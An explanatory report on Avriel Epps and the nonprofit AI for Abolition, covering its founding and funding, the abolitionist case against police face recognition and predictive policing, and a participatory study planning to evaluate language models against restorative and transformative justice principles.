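# Avriel Epps and AI for Abolition: Origins, Aims and Work

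## Who Avriel Epps is and how AI for Abolition began

AI for Abolition, also written AI4Abolition, is a US nonprofit that teaches people about artificial intelligence (AI) and is trying to build AI tools for communities harmed by policing and imprisonment. Abolition here means the movement to end prisons and policing and build other ways of keeping people safe. Avriel Epps, a computational social scientist at the University of California, Riverside, co-founded the organisation and is its executive director. Computational social scientists use large data sets and computer models to study how people behave. Epps mostly studies how software that ranks and recommends things affects young people, especially how they see their own race and gender.

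Most public information about AI for Abolition comes from Epps, the organisation itself or its funders. These sources are good evidence of what the organisation intends, but much weaker evidence of what it has achieved.

### From music research to algorithms

Epps earned a degree in communication studies from the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2013, with a thesis on racial attitudes and the rap that people listen to and share. In a 2017 journal article, she and her adviser, Travis Dixon, compared the themes of rap lyrics on traditional and new media. Between the degree and the article, according to her curriculum vitae (CV), she co-founded SeekU, an educational technology company that grew to ten employees and lasted until 2017.

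At Harvard, Epps moved from music itself to studying the systems that recommend it. She was a visiting research fellow at Spotify in 2018 and 2019, and in 2020 she and two co-authors published a conference paper on how artists of different genders fare in music streaming and recommendations. Her 2022 master's thesis in data science examined gender bias in music recommendations and compared listeners of different ages. She received her doctorate in education in 2024. Her doctoral thesis, *Algorithms, Abolition, and Adolescent Development*, examines how recommendation systems, programs that learn from past behaviour what to show a person next, affected adolescents' identity in the years of the Black Lives Matter movement. She has also audited YouTube from the outside, testing what its search returned for Black Lives Matter content after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. She has presented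 the audit at conferences, but her CV still lists the paper as in preparation.

Epps then spent a year at Cornell University, in the Citizens and Technology Lab led by J. Nathan Matias. According to Civic Science Fellows' *Avriel C. Epps*, a profile from the fellowship programme that placed her there, she was to bring a wider range of people into research on how humans and algorithms influence each other, on topics such as online harassment, racial prejudice and misinformation. Early in 2025 the podcast host Damiani, in *Avriel Epps*, announced that she would join Rutgers University that autumn. She went to Riverside instead, where she is assistant professor of critical quantitative methods. Danelski (2025), in *Scholar recognized for advancing social change through technology*, an article for the university's news service, confirms that post and her role at AI for Abolition. Tech Policy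 Press' *Avriel Epps*, a contributor's biography, also lists her as founding director of The Center for Liberatory AI Research.

### Abolition, and two alternatives to prosecution

Abolitionists usually describe their target as the prison-industrial complex. In the workshop paper *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) take the term from the journalist Eric Schlosser, who used it in 1998 for the officials, politicians and businesses whose interests push up spending on prisons whether or not the country needs them. Drawing on scholars such as Angela Davis and Ruth Wilson Gilmore, they argue that this system polices and imprisons marginalised communities too heavily and so maintains existing inequalities. Abolitionists want to do without police and prisons rather than make them fairer, as a reformer might, so they need to explain what would keep people safe.

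Data for Black Lives, an American organisation that later gave Epps a fellowship, describes abolition as "a process, not an end goal" in *Abolish Big Data*. On that reading, people can do abolitionist work long before any prison closes, by weakening harmful institutions and giving people alternatives to them. Since software won't empty jails, AI for Abolition's plans make most sense as this kind of work.

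The two alternatives that matter most to the organisation are restorative justice and transformative justice. Restorative justice aims to repair harm, often in a meeting, or circle, between the person who was harmed and the person who caused the harm. Transformative justice also tries to change the conditions that led to the harm, usually without police or courts. People who facilitate these processes are called practitioners.

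Suppose a sixteen-year-old takes a neighbour's bicycle and wrecks it. If the state prosecutes, a court decides whether he broke the law and what his penalty should be, and the neighbour takes part mainly as a witness. In a restorative process, the two meet, she tells him she was late for work all week, and they agree that he will pay for another bicycle out of his Saturday wages. A transformative process would include that conversation and also address why he took the bicycle. If the evening bus had stopped running and he had no other way home from his job, the group might organise lifts or keep a few shared bicycles so that other teenagers aren't left in the same position.

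A wrecked bicycle is an easy case to resolve, but both processes depend on people agreeing to take part, and neither definition covers what a community should do about someone who is violent and refuses. The distinction between the two is also not always clear. Wang and colleagues point out that understandings of both terms keep changing, so they study the wider community of people who practise alternatives to punishment.

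### The founding

The only founding date on record is 2023, the year Epps gives for the start of her role as "Co-Founding Executive Director". The fullest account of why the organisation was founded is *AI4Abolition*, an undated profile written in the organisation's own words on MovingWorlds, a platform for social enterprises. According to the profile, the co-founders had spent nearly a decade diagnosing how AI reinforces oppression in housing, health care, education and the criminal legal system. They came to think that exposing these harms was necessary but not enough, and that someone also had to imagine and build the alternatives.

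That account fits Epps's career only loosely. The earliest work on algorithms in her CV is the 2018 Spotify fellowship, which was about music and came five years before the founding. So "nearly a decade" must include either the other founders' work or her earlier research on race and media. The turn from criticism to building is clearer in the record, because her publications before 2023 were mostly studies of existing systems and essays about them.

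It is unclear who founded AI for Abolition with Epps. Salinas and Leung write in *A Peek Inside Our 2024 Pipeline* that every organisation their fund backed that season, including AI for Abolition, had more than one founder, but they give no names. Epps's CV, the MovingWorlds profile and the fellowship profiles don't name the other founders either. Most sources call Epps "a co-founder", while a 2026 interview, Echoing Green's *Leader Lens*, calls her simply the founder. The workshop paper does not describe her three co-authors, Carolyn Wang, Taylor Ferrari and Ra Ames, as founders, and Epps lists all three among the master's students she has mentored since 2024, which is after the founding date.

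New Media Ventures, a fund for progressive start-ups, labels AI for Abolition a nonprofit in *NMV 2024 Investments*, Salinas's list of the fund's grants and investments. Echoing Green, which funds social entrepreneurs, does the same in its fellowship profile. Neither source makes clear whether the organisation has its own tax-exempt status or operates under another charity, and no tax filing that would settle the question has been found.

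### How the aims have changed

The earliest statement of AI for Abolition's aims, the Roddenberry Fellowship's *Avriel Epps*, dates from Epps's time as a doctoral candidate. It describes an effort to dismantle "algorithmic injustice" through education, research, advocacy and new technology. AI for Abolition offers workshops to schools and grassroots groups and promises open-source tools (software whose code anyone may use and change), with JusticeGPT as the flagship. It aims to serve "marginalized groups" in general. Much of the statement's language comes from the academic study of algorithmic bias, which means systematic differences in how a computer system treats groups of people, to the disadvantage of some. The statement also refers to fairness, transparency and "reparative AI", a term it does not define.

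By the summer of 2024 the organisation had become more specific about its priorities, putting "Black and Indigenous women and youth leaders" first, according to Salinas in *Welcoming NMV's 2024 Cohort*, while welcoming anyone who wanted to use AI for equality and mutual aid. It now relied on AI literacy (an understanding of how AI operates) and open-source products that communities would lead. In the same announcement, Epps objected to a few companies controlling so much of AI and called for "a redistribution of computational power", the costly computing capacity that advanced AI depends on.

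The profile for her 2024–2025 fellowship, Data for Black Lives' *Avriel Epps*, describes AI for Abolition as an "algorithmic justice organization" that builds community power "with and around" AI and works toward alternatives to carceral systems (prisons, policing and punishment). It focuses on JusticeGPT and on young people of colour whom such systems have already affected. The following year's profile, Echoing Green's *Avriel Epps*, opens with the central idea of building the "collective political power" of Black, Indigenous and other people of colour by supporting them in developing AI themselves. It keeps most of the 2024 mission statement but adds that the organisation now puts "Black and Indigenous women, queer, and youth leaders" first.

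Over time, the statements shift from correcting unfair systems toward deciding who owns and directs them. The change may be smaller than it looks, because applicants write such profiles for particular funders, and a network of Black scientists and activists will look for different things than a fund for social entrepreneurs will. Public education and open-source tools appear in both the first statement and the latest, and the Roddenberry text already describes AI as a potentially "liberatory" force. The range of projects has grown, though. MovingWorlds lists a transformative justice platform called REPaiR and a planned California Data Union, through which people would bargain with technology companies over their data.

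### Backers and money

Six backers have a documented connection to AI for Abolition or to Epps's work on it. The sums and dates below come from her CV, except Echoing Green's date, which comes from its own profile. The last column shows whether Wang and colleagues thank the backer for making their research with practitioners possible.

| Backer | Award | Sum | Recipient | Thanked in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
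| Roddenberry Foundation | Fellowship, 2023 | $50,000 | Epps | Yes |
| New Media Ventures | Grant, 2024 | $50,000 | AI for Abolition | Yes |
| Marguerite Casey Foundation | Award, 2024 | $10,000 | Not stated | Yes |
| Data for Black Lives | Movement Scientist Fellowship, 2024 | $50,000 | Epps | No |
| Social Justice Partners LA | Systems Change Fellowship, 2024 | $10,000 | Epps | No |
| Echoing Green | Global Fellowship, 2025 | $100,000 | Epps | No |

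These figures do not show the organisation's budget, because four of the six awards are fellowships, which go to individuals, and no public record shows how much of each Epps spent on the organisation. The paper's acknowledgements show that three backers supported the research, but not how much of their money went into it.

The $1,035,358 total at the top of the grants list in her CV is an even less useful guide. It covers her whole career, including doctoral funding and a start-up grant from 2015. It also includes a €15,000 award that she declined and a $300,000 Heising-Simons Foundation grant that went to Matias, the head of the Cornell laboratory. Epps notes beside that entry that he was the recipient and she was a key contributor to the grant.

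Data for Black Lives chose five fellows from 223 applications, as it reported in *We the People*. The fellowship provided money, technical help and mentoring for twelve months, according to Data for Black Lives' *Meet the Inaugural D4BL Movement Scientist Fellows*, and the Wikimedia Foundation helped to pay for it. New Media Ventures found AI for Abolition in 2024, when it and the Kapor Foundation invited nonprofits working on AI to apply for funding. Salinas and Leung explain that they chose the proposal because most applicants wanted to limit the harm that AI does, and few proposed to use AI itself to change a system. They also liked the plan to involve affected communities throughout development, and hoped that a tool for schools could spread restorative practices that are hard to reproduce on a large scale.

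Epps's most recent honour came in October 2025, when she became the first recipient of the Dáaiyah Bilal-Threats Visionary Award. Danelski reports that it recognises her leadership, research and advocacy. The nonprofit that gives it, New Rising Ventures, is an affiliate of New Media Ventures, so the award is not a new, independent judgement of the organisation's work.

When New Media Ventures announced its grant, Salinas wrote, AI for Abolition still hoped to raise another $100,000 to get through the rest of 2024. It also wanted introductions to software developers, machine learning engineers and security specialists of colour who might advise it, consult for it or join its staff.

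## The argument about AI, policing, surveillance and race

Epps makes the case for AI for Abolition in two short texts. She gave a statement to The Good Trade, a lifestyle website, for Martin Luther King Day in January 2025. Later that year came the workshop paper by Wang and colleagues, of which she is the second author. Neither text sets out the argument step by step, but together they amount to this:

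1. AI systems trained on records of unequal treatment repeat that treatment.
2. Police and other authorities use AI to predict "risks", monitor people and justify punishment.
3. Better data cannot cure this, because people with power decide what gets built and for whom.
4. Criticism is therefore not enough, and someone has to offer alternatives.
5. So communities should build AI that serves care and repair.

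Much of the paper's evidence for steps 1 and 2 is dated. It includes a 2016 investigation of risk scores in criminal sentencing, a 2018 study of software that classified people's gender from their faces, and a 2020 magazine article on predictive policing. These works shaped the debate, but they can't show how today's systems behave.

### Face recognition

A face recognition program scores how alike the faces in two photographs are. During training, it is adjusted to give high scores to pictures of the same person and low scores to pictures of different people. To identify a suspect, police compare one image, often a still from a security camera, with a gallery of mugshots or other photographs. The program returns the faces that score above a chosen cutoff. A lower cutoff gives police more leads and misses fewer of the right people, but it also returns more innocent lookalikes.

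The mistakes are not spread evenly across races. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains why with an extreme case. A program trained on images of only one Black person would associate dark skin with that person and be poor at telling other Black people apart. Real training sets are less unbalanced, but the gap persists. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the ten best programs wrongly matched West Africans about 23 times as often, on average, as Eastern Europeans. Those tests used country of origin as a stand-in for race, and the chief scientist of one face recognition company puts the racial gap in practice at closer to 1.5 to one. The tests also used much better photographs than police often have.

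Step 1 fits this technology only loosely, because the training pictures come mostly from the web rather than police files. Past policing affects the results through the gallery. If police have arrested one group more often, a mugshot gallery will contain more of its members, and they will have more chances of a false match even when the program is equally accurate for everyone.

Yu and Wessler, in *more than a dozen wrongful arrests*, a 2026 article for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), list fourteen people whom US police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The Federation of American Scientists had found at least nine such arrests by March 2026. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* counts fifteen, but its fifteenth case is already on the ACLU's list. That list does not include Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom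 a Kentucky police force arrested in 2024 over a bad cheque, so the known total is at least fifteen.

That is a small number compared with how much police use face recognition. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests with its help in their first five years of using it. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that one in ten US police departments has the technology, while *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) gives a figure of at least 3,750 state and local agencies. But the list of wrongful arrests is a minimum, since people can't complain about a search they never hear of. Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail on Maryland warrants. According to Yu and Wessler, Maryland police had not told the court that her name came from face recognition.

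Most of the people on the list are Black, though Williams and several others are white. The police work was usually more complicated than Wang and colleagues suggest when they write of arrests "based on faulty FRT [face recognition technology] alone." In at least seven cases, officers put the match into a photo lineup and a witness picked it out, which is unsurprising when a program has selected that face for its likeness to the suspect and the other faces are fillers. Police also overlooked obvious differences, such as Trevis Williams being eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the man they wanted.

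So these arrests resulted from both a false lead and officers' failure to check it, and the law can address that failure. In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit against a detective proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

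### Predictive policing and risk scores

Predictive policing software uses past records to suggest where crime will happen or who will commit it. Step 1 of the argument fits this software much better. Roy Austin, a former civil rights official at the US Department of Justice, told Watkins in the 2026 podcast *A Line in the Sand* that the data send police back to places where they found something before, and that racial discrimination has always affected where police went.

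Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of drug dealing, but police send thirty patrols a week to the first and ten to the second. If each patrol makes one arrest, the records will show three times as much dealing in the first. A program that divides patrols according to those records will send thirty and ten again, and the next set of arrests will seem to prove it right. The effect should be weaker for burglary, because victims report burglaries regardless of where police patrol.

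Austin, an experienced lawyer, says that predictive policing has "no real proof case". This is his opinion, not a measurement, and he also complains that the public knows little about which AI tools the justice system uses. It is therefore harder to quantify the case against predictive policing than to explain it.

Step 2 also covers authorities other than the police, and schools are the most relevant to Epps's own work on young people. *No Data About Us Without Us* (Barabas and Okoh, 2025) describes a Florida school district that worked with police on secret databases of "at-risk youth", using risk scores to label children as likely criminals. It also cites a survey of 3,000 teachers in which nearly 90 percent reported at least one form of AI surveillance at their school. Barabas and Okoh help lead a coalition against such tools, and a figure that high must include some fairly ordinary monitoring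 software, but the survey still suggests that AI monitoring is now normal in schools.

### Whether better data would help

The best evidence for step 3 comes from Britain. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (October 2025) reports on the program that British police use to search their national database of custody photographs. The laboratory ran searches for people who were not in its test gallery, so any match was false. At one cutoff, the program returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black women was 9.9%. The gallery held about equal numbers from each group, so its make-up can't explain the gap. At a stricter cutoff, the false matches disappeared, and the program still found the right person in about 92% of searches for people who were in the gallery.

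Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* cites official documents showing that police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. The chiefs raised the cutoff, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* puts the number of searches at about 25,000 a month. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from the searches, but nobody knows how many people police questioned because of a false match.

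This is close to what Epps and her co-authors describe. A fairer setting existed, but the people in charge preferred the one that gave them more suspects. Still, "cannot" is too strong. The Home Office's *accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) reports that the laboratory has since tested a replacement program and found settings at which it searches accurately with no significant difference between groups. Evidently, better engineering can shrink the gap. Whether it stays small depends on the police, who can still ask to change the settings as a matter of "operational policy".

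Equal accuracy would also solve only part of the problem. Researchers writing in Scientific American argue that even a program that made no mistakes would probably make policing more unequal, because police already concentrate on many Black neighbourhoods and would use it most there.

### From alternatives to AI

Even if Epps is right that police AI does harm, technical fixes are unreliable, and people need alternatives to punishment, it doesn't follow that the alternatives need AI. The teenager and the neighbour in the bicycle example needed a facilitator, somewhere to meet and a way for him to get home at night. A community group with $50,000 could spend it on software or on a facilitator's wages, and steps 1 to 4 give no reason to prefer the software.

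Wang and colleagues supply part of the missing reasoning when they write that marginalised communities distrust AI, with good cause, and don't adopt it, so new AI makes existing inequalities worse. That is a reason to use AI only where it does something a community wants done. Austin gives a plausible example. He says Maryland Legal Aid uses AI in landlord and tenant disputes, where drafting a complaint quickly can keep someone from losing their home. The need is less obvious in restorative and transformative justice, and the paper treats it as an open question, to be answered by first asking practitioners what they would be comfortable using technology for.

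Step 5 is also in tension with the paper's own account of power. Wang and colleagues say AI costs so much to develop that a small elite controls it. If so, a small nonprofit will usually have to build on a large company's model, and that company would still set the price and terms even if the community decided what the tool is for.

### Reform, prison and refusal

Many people who worry about unfair policing would rather improve the police than do without them. *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), an essay in the New York journal Vital City, makes a practical case for using AI to do this. Chohlas-Wood, a former director of analytics at the New York City Police Department, observes that reforms add to the work of overworked staff, who have to examine what happens more closely and consider other responses. New York's call-diversion programme, for example, has missed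 a substantial portion of the calls that qualify. Hiring enough people would cost too much, so software that took over some of the work might revive stalled reforms. Austin would combine police and hospital data to find people who keep ending up in jail and emergency rooms, and offer them housing, work or money before the next arrest, although he calls the existing data "entirely crap". Reform appeals because it could help people who are in jail now, while abolition is a long way off.

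Epps could answer that British police had a reform available and dropped it because it was inconvenient. Detroit is a harder case for her, because police there have cut their face recognition searches by 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports. It took lawsuits over wrongful arrests, and a 2024 settlement that bars officers from seeking an arrest warrant on a face recognition lead and a photo lineup alone. Detroit's experience supports Epps's doubts about police reforming themselves, but it also shows that outsiders can force a department to change without abolishing it.

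Other critics think abolition itself is wrong. Turley (2026), a criminal defence lawyer, grants in *The Abolitionist Movement* that prison does not deal with the root causes of harm. But it removes people who are hurting others, and he thinks this protection justifies imprisoning rapists even if prison never reforms them. He adds that most people who live in bad conditions don't rape or harm anyone. The objection is hard to answer when someone violent refuses to take part.

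Epps's best reply is that most cases are less extreme, and that there is good evidence that restorative meetings reduce reoffending in some of them. In a 2013 review of ten randomised trials with 1,880 offenders, Strang, Sherman and colleagues found a modest fall in repeat offending over two years. Shem-Tov, Raphael and Skog (2024) studied a San Francisco programme for teenagers facing charges such as burglary and assault, with 143 young people assigned at random to the programme or to ordinary prosecution. Assignment to the programme lowered the chance of another arrest within six months by 19 percentage points, or 44 percent. However, the trials in the review covered people who were willing to meet, and the San Francisco teenagers could still face prosecution if they didn't complete the programme. The results support using restorative justice alongside courts, but they don't show that it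 would work without them, and they aren't evidence for or against transformative justice.

Some socialists also reject abolition in the name of "mass politics". *In defense of abolition* (2026), a statement by the socialist group Tempest, replies that politicians answered the 2020 protests with body cameras and training, and that police spending then went up. That is a fair complaint about reform, but it doesn't show that most voters would support abolition.

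Some of AI for Abolition's fellow abolitionists object to this kind of technology and would dismantle it. Ana María Rivera-Forastieri and Puck Lo, of the Community Justice Exchange, explained their position to Oulmane in *From Data Criminalisation to Prison Abolition*. They study the datasets that US authorities use to label migrants as threats, and want to abolish them because they think more oversight would not be enough. Lo doubts that carceral technology is distinct from other technology. Rivera-Forastieri warns against helping to build something harmful in the belief that it will be easier to take apart later. The danger for AI for Abolition is that a tool that stores accounts of who hurt whom would hold information a prosecutor might want.

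Epps could point out that the two organisers don't reject technology altogether. They had built their own online organising tool, and Rivera-Forastieri says activists have to experiment and admit what failed. That is a reason to build tools, but it doesn't show that any particular tool is safe. To answer the objection, AI for Abolition would have to show what data its software records, who can see that data and what happens when the police ask for it.

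### Earlier abolitionist work on technology

Abolitionists were writing about these questions well before 2023. Ruha Benjamin's 2019 book *Race After Technology* introduced the term "New Jim Code", a play on the Jim Crow laws that enforced racial segregation in the American South. Barabas and Okoh use the term for new tools that reproduce racial injustice but appear to be progress. The concept covers much of steps 1 to 3, and the book's subtitle includes the phrase "abolitionist tools".

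In "Abolish Big Data", Data for Black Lives treats big data as both a set of technologies and a way of deciding who gets to make decisions. It calls for breaking up the concentration of data in a few hands and giving data to the people who need it most. Epps's step 5 is similar, but concerns AI rather than data.

Algorithmic Ecologies, a framework from the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition and the activist group Free Radicals, is more of an organising method. Participants map the institutions and ideas behind an algorithm, and the people it affects, to work out where to apply pressure. The framework's worked example is PredPol, a predictive policing product. Other groups have used the method in campaigns over gang databases and bail. Alexis Takahashi of Free Radicals told Oulmane, in *Exposing Algorithmic Ecologies*, that technology can serve carceral ends as long as policing exists, so abolishing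 carceral technology means abolishing policing too.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless call their project, to the best of their knowledge, the "first academic initiative" to bridge abolition and AI. That is hard to accept, because their own reference list includes a 2023 paper by Williams and Haring, published at an academic conference on AI and ethics, that proposes an "abolitionist robotics". Elsewhere they make a narrower and much more plausible claim, that nobody had studied how well large language models, the systems behind chatbots, match the values of restorative and transformative justice practitioners. This claim also describes what is new about the project. Most of the earlier work explained or opposed harmful systems, while Epps and her co-authors want to choose and build a system for practitioners to use.

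## A tool for transformative justice: JusticeGPT, REPaiR and the study with practitioners

### JusticeGPT and REPaiR

The software that AI for Abolition set out to build has had two names. The first was JusticeGPT, which Data for Black Lives says would help young people of colour who had been caught up in the justice system settle conflicts and recover from harm without involving the state. MovingWorlds instead lists REPaiR, "a novel AI platform" for transformative justice dialogues within and between communities affected by the criminal legal system. The profile presents REPaiR as a "scalable alternative" to calling the police, which can end in someone's death.

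REPaiR is probably JusticeGPT under a new name, though neither AI for Abolition nor its funders have said so, and no source mentions both. The software has the same job in both descriptions, which share the unusual phrase "carceral state-sponsored systems". The new name also has a link to the organisation's research, since "Repair" is the first word in the title of a 2025 conference presentation by Wang and the same three colleagues, which their paper cites for the wider aims of their project. Still, REPaiR could be a second design that replaced JusticeGPT after the first was abandoned.

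AI for Abolition does not appear to have released JusticeGPT or REPaiR. Data for Black Lives wrote that AI for Abolition "is designing" JusticeGPT, and the MovingWorlds profile does not link to a working product. Epps's CV, whose latest dated entry is from December 2025, lists only one item under online tools, a guide to finding algorithmic bias that she made with other researchers. Echoing Green's profile mentions neither tool.

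The profiles also don't explain how the software would work, including whether two people in a dispute would type to a chatbot, whether a human facilitator would be present, and what would happen if one of the two made a threat. The study with practitioners gives a better idea of what the organisation might build.

### What the practitioners asked for

Wang and colleagues used participatory design, in which the people who will use a system or be affected by it help design it. They began by interviewing nine restorative and transformative justice practitioners from across the United States, who had nearly 100 years of combined experience. Seven were people of colour, four of them Black, and four were non-binary or queer. They ranged in age from 27 to 64.

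Six of the nine then joined all four researchers for what the team called a "dreaming session". The researchers first presented their findings from the interviews, so that the practitioners could correct them, and gave a short introduction to AI. The practitioners then split into three groups. Each group got a made-up scenario in which it had been called in to mediate a conflict, and imagined technology that might help. Finally, everyone came back together, compared ideas and decided which features mattered most.

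They settled on seven uses:

- writing educational material for participants or the public
- gathering background before a process begins
- preparing agendas and other paperwork
- recording the process, including transcripts and what the circle agreed
- analysing sessions, for example their tone, to give the practitioner feedback
- talking with the practitioner afterwards, so that they can reflect and unload emotionally
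- tracking patterns across cases to produce statistics about the practitioner's impact.

The platform in the funders' profiles is supposed to help people in conflict talk to each other, but most of this list would help the facilitator with her own work. Even when they had a conflict to mediate, the practitioners asked for a good deal of help with paperwork. An assistant like that could let a facilitator take on more cases, but each case would still need a facilitator, so it would be much harder to scale up than a platform communities could use by themselves.

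Wang and colleagues write that the chosen uses "do not interface with participants". This is true in that nobody in a dispute would chat with the software, but participants would read the educational material, and the software would need their voices to transcribe a session or analyse its tone. One practitioner imagined AI in the meeting itself, "listening to a restorative conference happening, maybe prompting questions".

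The change of direction may be a sign that the consultation worked. Participatory design is meant to let practitioners shape a project, and here they may have persuaded the organisation to give up an AI mediator for something more modest. The modest plan is also more realistic. *ProMediConv* (2026), a benchmark built from 972 Chinese legal mediation cases, found persistent weaknesses in how current language models mediate between several parties. However, the MovingWorlds profile is undated, so it is unclear whether AI for Abolition wrote it before or after hearing from the practitioners.

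A less flattering explanation is that the team asked facilitators what they wanted, and facilitators asked for help with facilitating. JusticeGPT was meant for young people, but the study included nobody under 27. A teenager who has sat through a circle might want something different, and so might someone who was harmed and refused to join one. Nine interviews can generate ideas, but they can't show what practitioners in general want, let alone what the people they serve want. Wang and colleagues also don't explain how they found the nine interviewees.

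### From principles to questions

The team drew six principles from the interviews, then worked out how a language model could follow or break each one. The first principle is that violence creates more violence. A model can break it by advising a practitioner to force an apology out of someone, or by describing the person in words that shame them. So the team wrote one question about the actions a model suggests and another about its language. They wrote twelve questions in total for the six principles.

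| Principle | What the questions check in a model's output |
|---|---|
| Violence creates more violence | It suggests non-violent actions, such as not imposing requirements on participants. It uses restorative language and avoids words like "punishment" and "should". |
| Conflict and harm depend on context and on people's social position | It considers race, gender and unequal power, or asks about them. It avoids stereotypes and uses inclusive words, such as "folks" for "guys". |
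| What people do to themselves they do to each other, and the reverse | It acknowledges that everyone involved is connected. |
| People need each other to be accountable and able to respond | It assumes that everyone involved can take responsibility for their actions. |
| "We can't spread what we don't practise" | It encourages practitioners to notice whether they are calm, watch for their own bias, respect their limits and lean on their community. |
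| Laws and rules sometimes get in the way | It recognises when courts or other official channels do more harm, and helps to find alternatives. It explains where institutions fall short. |

Some of these questions would be useful to anyone who mediates disputes. A facilitator who ignores that one party is the other's landlord will probably run a bad meeting. Other questions build in the abolitionist view. The two under the last principle give a model credit for identifying where institutions fail, but none of the twelve gives it credit for identifying when a practitioner needs an institution, such as when a child is in danger at home. None of the questions covers whether the advice is accurate or whether the person who was harmed will be safe.

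The questions also fit some of the seven uses better than others. It makes sense to ask whether advice about a tense meeting encourages the practitioner to check that she is calm, but the question has little relevance to a meeting agenda, and a good agenda could score badly on it. Wang and colleagues don't explain whether raters could skip questions that don't apply.

### The planned test

The researchers planned to collect examples of practitioners' real work and turn them into prompts for the seven uses. They would give the prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a less well-known system called Change Agent. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, each model would answer every prompt ten times. Even one prompt per use would produce 280 replies, and rating each reply once on all twelve questions would take 3,360 ratings.

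Annotators who specialise in social justice would see two replies to the same prompt and choose the one they preferred. People score less consistently when they are tired or have settled into a habit, and choosing between two replies reduces that problem. The annotators would also rate each reply from one to five on each question and highlight the words that led to the rating. Specialists in the field would rate replies too, and the team would judge the other annotators' reliability by how closely they agreed with the specialists.

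The team also planned a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings tend to rise and fall together. If replies that scored well on inclusive language nearly always scored well on restorative language too, the two questions might be measuring much the same thing.

Wang and colleagues want to use the simplest and most accessible model that meets the community's needs, even if another model scores higher, because practitioners have little money.

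All this would show which model best matches the values of practitioners like those in the study, which is what the team set out to learn. Because the specialists who define a correct rating probably share those values, it would not test whether the values lead to better outcomes.

The paper contains no test results, and none seem to have been published since. When the team wrote it, they were still collecting examples from practitioners. Epps's CV lists a poster on the project at a conference in August 2025 and a longer paper on the interviews, which she was still preparing for a conference on human-computer interaction. Its title, "Make AI Like Queer Black Women And I'm Not Scared", appears to quote a practitioner who would accept AI only on certain conditions. No published version seems to be available, so outsiders can't yet check how nine interviews led to these six principles.

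OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models. Scores for the old ones would now be of little practical use, but the team could test any model with the same prompts and questions.

### Style and judgment

An invented example shows what the ratings might reward. In the wrecked bicycle case, the neighbour has told the practitioner she is frightened of the boy's older brother, who plans to come to the meeting. The practitioner asks two models how to prepare.

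Model A's reply advises the practitioner to ring the neighbour first and ask whether she wants the brother there. If she doesn't, he should stay at home. At the meeting, the boy can explain what he did and offer to put it right. Model B's reply, which doesn't mention the brother, suggests that the practitioner take a few slow breaths and notice how her body feels, then welcome people into the circle and invite the boy to speak about his part in what happened.

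An annotator might score the two replies like this on three of the twelve questions:

| Question (invented scores, out of five) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply use restorative language and avoid words like "should"? | 2 | 5 |
| Does it assume that everyone can take responsibility? | 4 | 4 |
| Does it encourage the practitioner to check that she is calm? | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 7 | 14 |

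Model B gets twice the score, although only Model A's reply does anything to help the frightened neighbour. The plan offers some protection against this. Model A might earn some credit on the question about unequal power, and the annotators also choose the reply they prefer overall. If they kept preferring replies with low scores, the team would learn that the questions were missing something important.

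Wording matters in a conflict, and a sixteen-year-old who hears that he "needs to" apologise may well refuse. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (2026) describes an experiment with rules from nonviolent communication, a method of talking about conflict without blame. The rules required models to pay attention to the user's feelings, avoid early judgment and ask for clarification before giving advice. They reduced escalation in all nine combinations of model and simulated user, though a simulated user is easier to calm than a real neighbour. The result supports the team's question about non-judgmental advice more than its list of words to avoid, because the rules changed what the models did in the conversation.

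Other researchers also look at what happens after the model replies. In *From Moderation to Mediation*, Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025) tested language models as mediators in hostile arguments on Reddit. They scored the models' messages against principles, as Wang and colleagues plan to do, and simulated how the users would react. *ProMediConv* measures a mediator's success by how the parties' states change during the conversation. Judging the text alone is reasonable for agendas and leaflets, but to evaluate advice on how to run a circle, the team would also need to find out what happened when practitioners followed it.

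### A model with a community constitution

For later work, Wang and colleagues propose two systems of their own. One is a "community model" trained with a written constitution, a method that researchers at Anthropic published in 2022. Developers usually have people compare large numbers of replies, then train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. With a constitution, developers instead write down principles, and a second AI model evaluates the replies against them. A constitution for practitioners might include a principle favoring whichever reply puts less pressure on participants.

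The method's low cost makes it attractive to a small nonprofit, because training requires far less human labour. Wang and colleagues overstate this slightly when they write that the method "eliminates the need for human labour in the training process", since Anthropic's original experiment used people's ratings of how helpful the replies were. The community would still depend on whoever built the underlying model.

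Their other proposal leaves the model unchanged and adds a library of documents that the community has chosen. When a practitioner asks a question, the system searches the library and passes the most relevant parts to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Someone preparing a meeting about a theft at a school, for example, might get an agenda based on two that colleagues had written for similar cases. The community could remove any document it came to dislike. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether a library can change a model's values as well as its facts.

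Comparing the community model fairly with the commercial ones would be hard. The team plans to grade every model on questions drawn from its principles, but it would have trained the community model on the same values, so a high score for that model would be weak evidence that it is better. In a fairer test, practitioners who took no part in the study would choose between replies without knowing which model wrote them.

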